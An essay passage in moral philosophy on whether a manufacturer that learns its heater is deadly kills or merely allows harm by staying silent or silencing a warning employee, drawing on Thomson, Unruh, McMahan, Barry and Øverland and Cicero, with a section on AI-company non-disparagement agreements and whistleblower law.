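It is hard to defend both judgements at once. If her silence is so bad because it completes a killing, it is unclear why she may not kill one person to avoid completing the killing of five. If her silence is only a present failure to help, it is unclear why she may not help the larger number. According to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hanna argues that the promising explanations of either judgement tend to undermine the other. A utilitarian avoids the puzzle by rejecting both. As Unruh points out, utilitarianism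 implies that the poisoner should save the strangers from the pond and drive over the man.

About thirty years earlier, *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985) described a case much like the mountain road. An overworked surgeon carelessly gives five patients the wrong drug, and their organs fail. He could save them by cutting up a healthy young man who has come in for a check-up. If he doesn't, the five will die and he will have killed them. In a second version, he drugged them on purpose to inherit their money and has since repented. Thomson thinks he clearly may not operate in either version.

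Her explanation is that people have to choose between the options in front of them. The surgeon can't choose between killing one and killing five, because he has already given the five the drug. He can only operate on the young man or let it be the case that he will have killed his patients. A surgeon who still had to either drug five people or cut up one might be right to cut up the one.

### Persson's objections

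Persson uses cases like these to attack the doctrine of doing and allowing. In his best-known example, someone with a finger on the trigger of a gun feels the finger start to spasm. Unless the person suppresses the spasm, it will fire the gun and kill a man, Vic. In another example, someone has pushed Vic, who will fall into an abyss unless the same person now helps him.

Haji's review of Persson's 2013 book, *From Morality to the End of Reason*, sets out the argument from the spasm. Suppose that you may not kill Vic but may let him be killed. If you let the spasm run, you let Vic be killed, and you are the killer. So it seems that you may let yourself kill him. But if it would be wrong to kill him, it would surely be wrong to let yourself kill him. The doctrine therefore seems both to permit and to forbid letting yourself kill Vic.

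The contradiction is easy to avoid. Woollard points out in her review of *From Morality to the End of Reason* that most defenders of the doctrine only meant to permit *merely* letting people die. Jeff McMahan, for instance, holds that an agent lets someone die only if the agent did not cause that person's need for help. By this standard, the maker of the heater does not merely let the family die, since its product caused their need for help. But this standard doesn't establish how much worse the maker's silence is than the outsider's, or why.

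Persson foresaw this reply and raises further objections to it. He finds it mysterious that our present actions should matter more than our past ones. He also thinks it makes no moral difference whether a twitch or some outside event will kill Vic. His sharpest objection is that special concern about one's own wrongs has an air of "repulsive moral self-indulgence". He asks why, if violating people's rights is bad, anyone should worry more about their own violations than about everyone else's. A poisoner who leaves five strangers to drown so that she won't have killed anybody does seem to care a good deal about her own moral record.

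However, the poisoner's reason to warn the man must have something to do with him, because a concern for her own moral record doesn't explain it well. Thomson makes a related point about the surgeon, who can't justify cutting up the young man by saying that it would improve his own moral record. If the poisoner cared only about her record, she should be relieved to hear that her victim had died of a heart attack at noon, because then she would not have killed him. Anyone who understood what she owed him would be horrified. This alone doesn't show that her reason to warn him outweighs the lives of five strangers.

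Woollard defends both of the ideas that Persson attacks, but gives priority to present conduct. She argues that what I do now reflects what I decide now, whereas I can only reduce the effects of a killing that I might let myself commit, so I may not normally kill to avoid letting myself kill. Past conduct still matters, because people must make greater sacrifices to save someone whom their own body or behaviour has put in danger. On her view, permissions to allow harm exist so that other people's needs can't take over one's body and resources. Requiring someone to deal with a threat in which they play a large part does not seem to put them at other people's disposal in the same way.

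Her answer to the spasm case relies on the special relationship people have with their own bodies. That part of her answer doesn't apply to a company, since a heater in somebody's living room is not part of the company's body. The case against the company has to rest on what it did in the past.

Persson's view does little to excuse a silent firm either. According to Haji, Persson wants a morality in which reasons to help people can be as strong as any reasons not to harm them, and we can be as responsible for what we let happen as for what we do. If Persson is right, the maker of a hazard has no special duty to warn, but only because an outsider's duty to warn is far stricter than most people think.

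### One long act or an unusual way of allowing

Unruh considers three ways of classifying the poisoner's silence. One treats the poisoning and the silence as a single act of doing harm that lasts from the morning until teatime. This is a natural description once the man is dead. Thomson also remarks that "some killings themselves include lettings die", namely those in which the killer has time to step in and doesn't.

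This explains why the poisoner should warn her victim before saving the strangers, but then it is hard to see why she must not drive over the man on the road. Supporters of the single-act view need a separate reason to give priority to present conduct. They might say that people have more control over what they do now than over what they did this morning.

Another of Hanna's cases, Two Buttons, makes this reason look incomplete. Last week a woman started a process that would have killed five people. Five minutes ago she pressed a button that will save them but kill one other person. She can now press a second button that will cancel the first, so that the one lives and the five die. Both threats come from things she has already done, so her control over the present doesn't favour either group.

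Suppose a heater firm faces a similar choice. It has posted sealing kits to five households with leaking valves, knowing that the fumes from one kit will kill a neighbour, and it can still recall the parcels. Hanna thinks defenders of the doctrine would have to say that the firm should recall them, because it is odd to forbid someone to start a process but allow them to let it run. Unruh is less sure, because the five households are no longer in danger once the parcels are on their way, and recalling the parcels would endanger them again.

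Hanna suggests that in such cases we give more weight to whichever harmful act is closer to the present. Unruh replies with a version in which both acts lie in the future. The woman knows that she will start the process that threatens the five and will later press the first button, which she can disable now. If Hanna's suggestion were right, the woman should prevent the earlier act from killing the five, and so should leave the button working. But it seems permissible to disable it and spare the one. Unruh concludes that our judgements depend on the order of the threats, and that we object more to letting ourselves create a new threat than to leaving an old one alone.

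Unruh also asks whether people may give up their power to change course later. If we ought to reverse wrong decisions when we can, it seems equally plausible that we ought to keep the means of reversing them. This would count against a company that shredded its customers' addresses to avoid ever having to decide whether to warn them.

One could also put the poisoner's silence in a new category between doing and allowing, which Unruh calls "dallowing". She rejects this option because we would still need to know whether dallowing harm is much harder to justify than merely allowing it or only slightly harder, and because new categories would make the original distinction less useful.

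She prefers to say that the poisoner only allows harm at noon, but in an unusual way, because what the poisoner does then determines whether her act that morning will have been a killing. The maker's silence allows harm in the same way, because it determines whether the sale will have poisoned a family.

Some ordinary cases of allowing harm are also unusually hard to justify, for example when the victim is a friend or the agent has promised to help. Unruh argues that such factors don't explain the teapot case. The poisoner should still save her victim first if he is a stranger, or if somebody pressured her into poisoning him. The same is true even if she never meant to hurt anyone and hid the poison in the pot only because it was the one place safe from a mad poisoner. Her having made the danger seems to matter in its own right.

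### What the poisoner owes her victim

Unruh explains why it matters by appealing to special obligations. People who wrong others generally have to prevent the resulting harm or make up for it. The woman wrongs the man as soon as she poisons the teapot, before he drinks anything, because she exposes him to a terrible risk. She therefore owes him a rescue that she doesn't owe to the strangers in the pond.

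This kind of obligation seems to have about the right strength. Someone who has borrowed money should usually pay it back before giving to charity, but may not rob a third person to do so. Likewise, the poisoner should put her own victims before strangers, but may not kill the man on the road to save them. Understanding her duty this way also helps answer the charge of self-indulgence, since she acts on the man's claim against her rather than on a wish to stay innocent.

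Hanna had considered this explanation and rejected it because of a case about a sleepwalker. The sleepwalker has a condition that will make her violent in her sleep unless she buys an expensive drug. Giving the money away would prevent much more harm than buying the drug. It still seems that she ought to buy the drug, even though she hasn't wronged anyone yet and so has nothing to make up for.

Unruh answers that people can also have special obligations to those they will foreseeably wrong. Someone who tends to drive home drunk should book a taxi before going out, even if donating the fare to an effective charity would save a life. It also seems not to matter whether a woman has just poisoned a drink or knows that some compulsion will make her poison it in five minutes. Either way, she owes it to the drink's owner to pour it away now. Even if nobody can owe anything to people they haven't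 yet wronged, Unruh can still say that the sleepwalker has an indirect obligation to avoid getting into a position where she would owe them something.

This last reply is weaker than the others. It gives the sleepwalker a reason to avoid wronging people, which nobody denied, but doesn't explain why her own future wrong should outweigh a larger number of lives. The dispute about future wrongs makes little difference to a firm that has already sold its heaters, though it would matter more to one that could still check a product before launching it.

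Unruh admits that our judgements give a surprising amount of weight to a person's own conduct. In one of her examples, the poisoner can't remember whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea. She can either go back and pour it away or save five strangers who have certainly swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks it is at least permissible for the poisoner to go back, even if she is only 75% sure that the tea contains poison. If this is right, a maker couldn't dismiss its duty to warn by pointing out that one bad test on one used heater proves little about the rest. But the verdict is hard to justify under any theory of special obligations, since the strangers are in greater danger and the poisoner would be leaving them to die because of something she may not have done.

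### A maker that did nothing wrong when it sold the heater

The firm in the heater case tested its product with ordinary care, so it probably wronged no one by selling it. If special obligations come only from wrongs, the firm may owe the family no more than the outsider does.

Unruh tests this objection on an innocent poisoner, who puts arsenic in the tea because one of the victims has labelled the jar as sugar. Unruh thinks the poisoner, once she discovers the mistake, should still drive back to the people with the teapot instead of saving strangers. Unruh compares her to the philosopher Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who takes every precaution and still runs over a child. We often assign such people some responsibility for what happened, although they are not at fault. Unruh suggests the innocent poisoner should accept responsibility too, and so take on special obligations to the victims.

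This reply loses much of the advantage of appealing to wrongs. Persson wanted to know why it should matter so much that a danger is one's own. Unruh could answer that the poisoner had wronged her victim and owed him something. When the poisoner is innocent, the answer seems to be that she should take responsibility because she did it, which is close to what Persson wanted explained.

A defender could say that the firm innocently wronged its customers, like someone who takes another person's umbrella by mistake and still has to return it. However, every manufacturer exposes its customers to some unknown risk, and most of the heaters will never leak. If the firm wronged thousands of people by selling them a carefully tested heater, such wrongs are very common, and it is hard to believe that each creates a duty that could outweigh two lives.

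Pointing to a future wrong, as with the drunk driver, doesn't explain why the firm has a duty to warn the family. The only wrong the firm could still commit is staying silent, and silence would wrong the family only if the firm already had a duty to warn them.

The judgement about the innocent poisoner may also be less secure when the product is a heater. Suppose a man who builds heaters alone is driving to warn the only family that bought a faulty model when he comes across two strangers in a burning car. The heater passed every reasonable test, and he sold it two years ago. It seems much less clear that he should drive on than that the malicious poisoner should. Still, he appears to have a stronger reason to keep going than an outsider who was driving to warn the same family.

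Perhaps the stronger reason applies even when no one has done wrong. *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (Barry, 2019) defends the idea that people have stricter responsibilities when they "give rise to cost", meaning that their location, movements or agency leave someone in serious need who would have been fine without them. The victim can then complain that she is in danger only because of what they did. The family could say this to a blameless firm but not to the outsider, whose absence would have changed nothing.

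This test for the maker's duty covers too much in some cases and too little in others. The delivery driver who brought the heater and the neighbour who recommended it also helped to put the family in danger. Perhaps they should feel more obliged than a stranger to pass on a warning, but hardly as obliged as the manufacturer. If a rival firm would have sold the family a heater with the same bad valve, they would have been in danger even without the maker, yet its duty to warn them doesn't seem to disappear. Barry accepts elsewhere in the article that people can contribute to a harm without making a difference to whether it happens. When ten people each tip waste into a river, and the waste from any five would have killed a woman downstream, all ten are responsible. The better ground for the firm's duty may therefore be that it contributed to the danger, whether or not the family would have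 been safe without the firm.

Øverland (2011), in *Dividing Harm*, defends a view of this sort. He argues that "innocent aggressors", who threaten others through no fault of their own, must accept higher costs to protect their potential victims than innocent bystanders must. If the harm can be divided, they should take a fair share of it, and otherwise they should take a fair share of the risk. He bases this on a contractual theory, which in general means justifying a rule by appeal to what people could agree to. A blameless manufacturer resembles an innocent aggressor in that its product threatens people although it did nothing wrong. On this approach it would have to spend more on a warning than the outsider would, but perhaps not as much as a firm that had knowingly sold a deadly heater. (Some legal systems also impose duties on people who have innocently created a danger.)

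How much the maker's contribution matters may depend on how much sacrifice a warning requires. *Poverty and the Moral Significance of Contribution* (2005), an earlier article by Øverland, argues that having caused someone's need does not affect the duty to help when the need is severe and helping requires little sacrifice. It can still affect blame, compensation and how people should share the burden of helping. If so, when a warning takes one letter, the outsider and the maker are equally bound to send it. The maker's contribution becomes important when the warning would require a large sacrifice or get in the way of helping somebody else.

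This fits the teapot cases better than it may seem to. Telling the man not to drink his tea takes almost no effort in itself, and any passer-by who knew about the poison ought to tell him. The puzzle arises only when warning him means leaving other people to drown.

The blameless maker may also do more than allow harm. Thomson points out that if the driver of a runaway trolley just sits there and lets it hit five people, he kills them. He did nothing wrong by setting off, and he learned of the danger only when the brakes failed, but his innocence at the start doesn't make him a bystander. Thomson admits it isn't easy to say why he counts as killing them. Part of the reason may be that he is still driving. The heater firm is less like the driver because it gave up control when it sold the heater. A company that kept running its product for its customers, as developers of AI systems often do,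 would be more like him.

### Selling a heater already known to be deadly

The puzzle changes if the firm knew about the valve when it sold the heater. The sale is dangerous because the buyer doesn't know about the valve. A buyer who did know would have refused the heater or had it repaired. The firm's conduct therefore can't be divided into a harmless sale and a mere failure to warn. Similarly, a woman who hands her guest a cup of poisoned tea and says nothing is poisoning him, and her silence is part of how she does it.

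Selling the heater without a warning is likewise a single harmful act. On Foot's account, the firm starts the sequence that leads to the deaths, as her merchants did when they sold poisonous oil. The conflict between past and present conduct also disappears, because the firm has not yet made the sale when it decides what to do. It would still be wrong for the firm to sell one deadly heater even if the profit would pay for the rescue of two strangers.

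The innocent maker's sale and later silence can't form a single act in this way. When the firm sold the heater, it knew of no danger to warn the buyer about. Its silence began two years later, when the test result arrived, so we have to ask separately what it should have done then.

A firm that knowingly sells a dangerous heater and keeps quiet is in the same position as the malicious poisoner at noon. It has wronged its customers, so Unruh's account clearly applies, and every day it can still prevent the sale from becoming a killing. A firm that negligently skipped a standard safety test has also wronged its customers, much as Thomson's tired surgeon wronged his patients. In practice, much of the argument about a supposedly blameless maker is likely to be about how careful it was.

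Suppose a firm learns on Monday night that its heaters can leak dangerously, but keeps selling them on Tuesday. One family bought a heater on Monday morning and another bought one on Tuesday. Both heaters are now leaking, and the firm has time to ring only one family. If special obligations come from wrongs, it should ring the family that bought on Tuesday, because it sold them the heater knowing of the danger. Some people may accept this. Anyone who would rather toss a coin has a reason to think that the obligation comes from having put both families in danger, and that the firm's guilt for the Tuesday sale affects how much we should blame it but not whom it should save.

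### When a company is still the same agent

People can let themselves do harm only if they are the same people who did the earlier act. It is less obvious when a company is still the same company. A heater firm might replace its directors, move its factory and change its name within two years.

Unruh sets two conditions for an agent to be able to let itself do harm. It must be able to do or allow harm, which requires that its behaviour can affect what happens. It must also persist over time so that we can clearly identify it as the agent of both the earlier act and the later failure. She thinks governments and companies can meet both. A government that pays for coal-fired power stations can let itself do harm fifty years later by failing to act on climate change, even if all the people in it have been replaced.

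Her other example is a city council that bought cheap switchboards for its railway. If the switchboards turn out to be faulty and the council doesn't replace them, it lets itself do harm. A pressure group that could have persuaded the council to replace them, but didn't bother, merely allows the harm, provided that it had no part in the purchase. In the heater case, the maker corresponds to the council and the outsider to the pressure group.

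New managers therefore can't excuse the firm by saying that they have sold only safe heaters since they took over. Unruh rejects a similar argument about climate change, that people today meet their obligations by keeping their own emissions low, even though the wider group they belong to, such as the developed nations, caused the problem in the past. A director who joined last month never sold a bad valve, so as a private person she may only be allowing harm. But when she decides for the firm not to warn its customers, the firm lets itself do harm.

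Barry discusses Holly Lawford-Smith's objection that groups without any coordination can't prevent or cause things in the relevant sense, because they can't act intentionally. Barry disagrees and thinks that even a loose group of wealthy people can fail in its duties to the poor. The dispute hardly affects a single manufacturer, which has managers, records and a way of making decisions. It would matter if someone accused the whole heater trade of keeping quiet about a fault that many small firms had each discovered in their own products.

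Takeovers are harder to judge by Unruh's conditions. If a larger company buys the heater firm's shares and runs it as before, the firm that sold the heaters still exists and still owes its customers a warning. If the firm closes down and the buyer takes only the factory and the customer list, the buyer is a different agent. It never sold these heaters, and although it can now send the letters, so could the outsider if he had the addresses. The buyer might agree to take over the old firm's obligations, as it might its debts. Otherwise, once the firm closed, nobody would owe its customers more than a stranger does.

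## Stopping others from warning

Like the maker that files the test result, the silencing maker gives the family no warning, but it also stops someone else from giving one. Its employee would have written to the buyers if the firm had not threatened to fire and sue her. A company can do something similar by suppressing a report that was about to come out, or by pressing a journal not to publish a finding.

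Because the firm also made the heater, we can't easily tell how much of our reaction comes from the threat. Suppose instead that a gas supplier, which had no part in making the heater, hears about the employee's plan and threatens to get her brother sacked unless she drops it. The supplier never put the family in danger, but it seems to have behaved much worse than the outsider. The outsider only failed to protect the family, whereas the supplier stopped them from getting protection they would otherwise have had.

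Part of the difference is that the threat wrongs the employee, whatever happens to the family. But if the supplier instead pays her well for her silence and she gladly accepts, nobody has wronged her, and she shares the blame. The family is just as badly off, though, and the supplier still seems more to blame than the outsider.

### The firefighter's net

Philosophers usually approach this kind of conduct through an example from Jeff McMahan, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone jumps from a burning building. A firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath and runs off to help elsewhere. An enemy of the falling person then removes the net, and the person dies. Most people would say that the enemy killed the victim, even though he never touched him.

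Other cases of removing a barrier seem quite different:

- A man has given his accountant full power of attorney. Because of a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away a tenth of the man's income to save people in a remote village. The man telephones to stop him.
- A doctor has just put a patient on a respirator when five more arrive who will die without it. The doctor unplugs the one to save the five.
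- An innocent man is standing on a gallows with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor.

The man on the telephone and the doctor seem only to let people die, while the person at the gallows clearly kills. Yet all three take away something that would have kept someone alive.

Quinn and Bennett treat every such case as doing harm, because the death results from something the agent does. On their view, anyone who threatens the employee into silence does harm to the family, whether it is the maker or the gas supplier. But their view also implies that the man who telephones his accountant does harm to the villagers, which is hard to believe.

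Foot took the opposite view and counted removing any barrier as enabling, which for her is a way of allowing harm. Rickless defends this position in *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm* (2011), where he holds that enabling harm is morally equivalent to allowing it.

Rickless thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement about the net. If the firefighter moves the net to catch five other people instead, he seems only to let the one die, and Rickless would say the same of a passer-by who moved it for that reason. Rickless treats the gallows differently because nothing was threatening the man before someone pulled the lever, so pulling it starts a new harmful sequence instead of unblocking an old one.

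On this view, a firm that stops its employee from warning the family is in the same category as the outsider, because the valve was already a threat to them. Some cases support the comparison. Suppose the employee is about to ring the family on a phone with credit for one call, and a colleague grabs it to warn five other families about a leaking gas main. That seems acceptable, and it would be surprising if taking the phone counted as killing one family to save five.

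However, malice doesn't explain why the maker that silences a warning seems worse than the outsider. The maker has nothing against the family and only wants to avoid the expense of a recall. Suppose the outsider would lose his job if the test result came out. Many people would excuse him for keeping quiet, but few would excuse him for threatening a colleague who was about to speak. If enabling harm were no harder to justify than allowing it, the same excuse should work in both cases.

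*Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2015) argues that they are not. Part of the argument concerns people who act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place, or that someone will put one there. Owners of a heater may well assume that an engineer who found a deadly fault would be free to tell them. If so, the firm's threat to the engineer removes a protection they were reasonably counting on.

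### Who provided the warning

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan looks for the criteria we use to decide whether withdrawing life-saving protection counts as "killing" or "letting die". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that withdrawing protection merely allows harm if the agent provided it and it is either not yet operating or not self-sustaining, meaning that it needs more from the agent. Otherwise, withdrawing it does harm.

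This gives plausible results for the firefighter's net and the accountant. The enemy didn't provide the net, so he does harm by taking it. The man on the telephone withdraws his own money before it reaches the village, so he merely allows the deaths.

McMahan's criteria also imply that some ways of suppressing a warning do harm, while others merely allow it. If a director drafts a warning letter to customers but tears it up before anyone posts it, the firm merely allows harm, because it withdraws its own protection before that protection takes effect. The same is true if the firm buries an internal report that it had planned to release. But if it presses a journal not to publish somebody else's finding, it does harm, because it removes protection that it never provided. It would also do harm if its fitter peeled a warning label off the family's heater, even though the firm had put the label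 there, because the label was already working and needed nothing more from anyone.

The employee's letter is harder to classify, because both she and the firm contributed to it. The firm could compare her to the accountant. It paid for the laboratory and her hours, it owns the report, and she learned about the valve while working on its behalf. McMahan accepts that one person can act for another, or that several people can act as a team, and this is how he explains why a second firefighter may move a net that the first put up. If the employee was acting for the firm, then the firm provided the warning and may withdraw it before she posts it.

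But the employee wasn't acting for the firm when she decided to write. Although she ran the test on its behalf, she would have been warning the buyers against its wishes. The warning was therefore her own, even though the firm had paid for the knowledge.

A person can own what a warning depends on without providing the warning. Suppose the firefighter has no net and uses a nearby shop's awning without asking, and the shopkeeper snatches it back. The shopkeeper owns the awning but never offered it as protection. By McMahan's criteria, as the encyclopedia states them, he seems to do harm. If only ownership mattered, he would be more like the man on the telephone.

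Information also differs from money and awnings in that the firm would still have its report after the employee wrote to the buyers. The firm could lose sales, its reputation or a lawsuit, but owning a test report doesn't obviously include a right to avoid those losses. It would have a better complaint if she published the design of a new valve, because the design is worth less once competitors have it, but she can tell people to turn the heater off without revealing the design.

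### Whether the warning was already a barrier

The enemy took a net that was already under the window, whereas the employee hadn't yet posted her letter. One could argue that the firm removed no barrier, because none existed yet.

An example from Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, fits the firm better. A cart is rolling downhill towards Tom, who will be safe if he gets out of the way. John puts a rock on the ground, the rock stops Tom, and the cart hits him. John blocks Tom's escape rather than removing a barrier between him and the cart. Likewise, the family could have escaped by learning about the valve and turning off the heater, and the firm's threat blocked that escape.

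The timing also seems to matter little. If the enemy had tripped the firefighter on his way to the window, that would have been hardly any better than taking the net a minute later. Frightening the employee before she writes seems about as bad as stealing her letters from the postbox. On McMahan's criteria, too, the fact that a warning isn't yet operating matters only if the person who stops it is the one who provided it.

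A better defence is that the warning might never have come. The philosopher Matthew Hanser treats preventing people from being saved as a separate category, but he limits it to cases in which the rescue was actually on its way. If the employee would have lost her nerve anyway, the firm prevented nothing, whatever it intended. This gives an unscrupulous firm a reason to silence her early, when nobody can be sure what she would have done.

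The firm might instead let her write but insist that she replace the paragraph about carbon monoxide with advice to have the heater serviced, which would weaken the warning without removing it. Philosophers disagree about weakened barriers too, though mainly in discussions of pregnancy. Elselijn Kingma and Woollard argue that people who contaminate a barrier are not doing harm in the standard way, because they affect the victims only through the victims' use of it. In *Non-Standard Doing of Harm Without a Justificatory Bypass*, Reed and Hershenov (2026) reply that the harm may still be wrongful, though less so than the same harm to someone who didn't depend on the agent's help. The firm could not claim even this reduction, because the family depended on the employee's help, not the firm's.

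### Whether silencing needs its own category

Hanser treats preventing someone from being saved as separate from both killing and letting die. Other things being equal, he thinks it is morally on a par with letting the person die, but it is worse if what the victim needs doesn't belong to the agent. The gas supplier had no claim to the employee's letter, so its threat was worse than letting the family die. The maker might say that it owned the report, which reopens the dispute about who owned the warning.

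In *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources*, Hall (2008) gives rights over resources an even larger role. He distinguishes denying resources from standard cases of doing and allowing harm, and thinks the moral status of a denial depends largely on who has a right to the resource. In his view, the rights that protect people from standard harms don't depend on politics, but a political society can decide how to distribute resources.

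This view fits test reports fairly well, because the law largely determines who controls them. If a country gave people a legal right to any finding about a danger in their own homes, a firm that suppressed one would be denying them something that belonged to them. But if the law let firms keep every finding secret, a firm could threaten the only person who was going to warn a family and then say it had denied the family nothing, which would be a poor excuse for the threat.

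Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call the third category enabling harm and, unlike Foot, don't treat it as a kind of allowing. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains that on their view a person enables harm if their action is relevant to it but no complete causal process links the two. If Sue removes a rock that would have stopped a rolling cart before it hit someone, she enables the injury. If the rock was holding the cart still at the top of the hill, she does harm by removing it, because she releases the energy that carries the cart into the victim.

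Barry and Øverland support their view with evidence about how people classify such cases. Nearly everyone agrees that pushing a cart into someone is doing harm and that failing to stop a cart is allowing harm. People disagree about removing the rock. They are much more likely to say that Sue does harm if she knows what will happen and could easily have left the rock alone. In an experiment about compensation, Barry and colleagues found that people treat enabling harm more like doing harm when the agent is culpable, and more like allowing harm when the agent is innocent.

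By that standard, the maker that silenced the employee should compensate the family almost as if it had released the gas itself, while a postroom manager who innocently delayed the employee's letters should not. This is evidence of how people judge, but they could be mistaken. Barry and Øverland also argue that enabling harm differs morally from allowing it, partly because an enabler sometimes has to sacrifice more to protect the victim.

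Woollard doubts that physical ideas such as energy can settle these questions. A bank transfer or a new law can be part of the sequence that leads to a harm, even though neither physically pushes anything. So can the firm's threat, which works through what the employee believes the firm will do to her. For Woollard, whether stopping a warning does harm depends on who has a claim to the warning that doesn't rest on need. If the family had such a claim, the firm probably did them harm. If only the firm had one, it merely allowed the harm, though Woollard thinks allowing harm by an action still differs morally from allowing it by doing nothing.

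Foot, Rickless and Hanser all hold that, other things being equal, enabling harm is no harder to justify than allowing it. The case of the outsider who gags his colleague to keep his own job counts heavily against Foot and Rickless. Hanser can answer that other things are not equal in this case, because the warning belonged to the colleague, not the outsider.

### OpenAI's leaving agreements

Companies can also restrict speech before anyone has a particular warning to give. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, when leaving OpenAI in 2024, had to either sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or risk losing nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

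It matters that the equity had vested. If a company offers a departing employee extra money to keep quiet, she is no worse off if she refuses. Threatening to take away what she has already earned is closer to the heater firm's threat of dismissal.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies have a great deal of private information about the risks of their systems and only weak obligations to share it, while broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

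The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They accepted that companies may protect trade secrets, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it before going public.

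Unlike the heater case, the letter doesn't identify a particular danger that an agreement had kept from the public. Suppose the heater firm had made every departing employee promise never to criticise its products, years before anyone knew about the valve. A former employee later sees the test result and keeps her promise. The firm does nothing to her that winter and blocks no warning that she was about to send. But if it knows that the promise is keeping her quiet and doesn't release her, it lets its own earlier act keep a warning from the family. That is close to letting itself do harm, even if the promise seemed harmless when she made it.

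### Legal protection since the letter

California has since passed SB 53, a law on advanced AI that requires companies to publish safety frameworks and protects some whistleblowers. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects safety disclosures only if they concern "catastrophic" risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A similar rule for heaters would not protect an employee who feared that a valve would kill one family. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who the law covers and weakened its safeguards.

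Federal whistleblower protection has gaps. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the main federal statute covers only government employees, and that laws for private companies mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. That standard could cover a fault like the one in the heater. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

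The bill went to a Senate committee and was still there in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections, extended to contractors. A discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, also has whistleblower provisions. In September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that Congress was not expected to vote on AI regulation soon. The defence bill was further along. By mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

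## Keeping silent, concealing and deceiving

Unlike the silencing maker, a maker that simply files the test result doesn't go out of its way to stop a warning. Many people would still say that it deceived its customers, because it knew something they badly needed to know and let them carry on as if nothing were wrong. If they are right, the firm has broken a duty not to deceive, whether or not it also did physical harm. But it isn't obvious that saying nothing can deceive anybody.

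### The grain merchant and the unhealthy house

Cicero's *De Officiis* (1913 translation), a book on moral duties that the Roman statesman wrote in 44 BC, contains a famous early discussion of keeping silent. Cicero imagines an honest merchant who brings a large cargo of grain from Alexandria to Rhodes, where a famine has made food extremely expensive. On the way, the merchant saw other grain ships heading for Rhodes. If he tells the Rhodians, the price will fall, so he wonders whether he may keep quiet and sell first.

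Cicero gives the two sides to the Stoic philosophers Diogenes of Babylon and his pupil Antipater. Antipater thinks the buyer should know everything the seller knows, because people are born to serve one another's interests. Diogenes thinks the seller must declare the defects the law requires him to declare and must not misrepresent anything, but may otherwise get the best price he can. When Antipater accuses the merchant of concealing the other ships, Diogenes answers that not revealing something is different from concealing it. He says he isn't concealing the nature of the gods from Antipater just because he isn't explaining it at the moment, though that knowledge would be worth far more than knowing the price of wheat. He adds that if fellowship leaves nobody with anything of his own, people should give their goods away instead of selling them.

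The other case is closer to the heater. A man sells a house that people think is healthy, and only he knows that it is unhealthy and likely to collapse. Antipater says that his silence is worse than refusing to show a lost traveller the way, which Athens forbade on pain of a public curse, because the seller knowingly leads the buyer astray. Diogenes replies that the seller forced nobody to buy and didn't even recommend the house. He argues that since people don't call it fraud when an owner advertises a badly built villa as a fine one, saying nothing can hardly be fraud. He adds that it would be absurd for an auctioneer to announce that he had an unhealthy house for sale.

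Antipater seems to overstate his case, since the buyer had the wrong idea about the house before the seller kept quiet. But Diogenes assumes that buyers can judge for themselves. They may be able to judge whether a villa is fine, but they are less able to judge whether timber inside a wall is rotten, and the owners of the heater have no way to judge a gas they can't see or smell.

Cicero decides that both sellers should have spoken. He agrees with Diogenes that keeping quiet about something isn't always concealing it. By his definition, people conceal what they know when, for their own profit, they want others who have an interest in knowing it to stay ignorant. (The 1913 translation has them "trying" to keep others from finding out, but the Latin verb only means "want".) Silence in the example about the gods is therefore not concealment, because Diogenes gains nothing from Antipater's ignorance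 of theology.

By this definition, the maker conceals the fault if it files away the test result to save the cost of a recall, but not if a manager loses the report. The outsider usually conceals nothing, though he would if he kept quiet to protect his shares in the gas supplier. The verdict depends on motive, as it did for Quinn's passenger on the train. That is less strange here, because Cicero objects to exploiting people's ignorance, which is hard to do without wanting to gain from it.

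His legal examples fit this reading. Roman priests had ordered Claudius to pull down part of his house because it blocked their view of the sky, and he sold the house without mentioning the order. The judge, Marcus Cato, made him pay for the buyer's loss. In another case, Gratidianus sold a house back to the man who had sold it to him, and didn't mention a legal burden on it. His lawyer argued that the buyer already knew about the burden, so nobody had deceived him. Cicero doesn't report the verdict, but if the wrong lies in exploiting ignorance, the lawyer's argument was a good one.

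Cicero also compares advertising a bad house to setting a snare, which can catch an animal even if nobody drives the animal into it. The comparison fits a seller who knows about the defect when he advertises. The heater's maker didn't know about the defect when it sold the heaters. Its silence began only after the customers had paid, so it can profit from their ignorance only by avoiding an expense.

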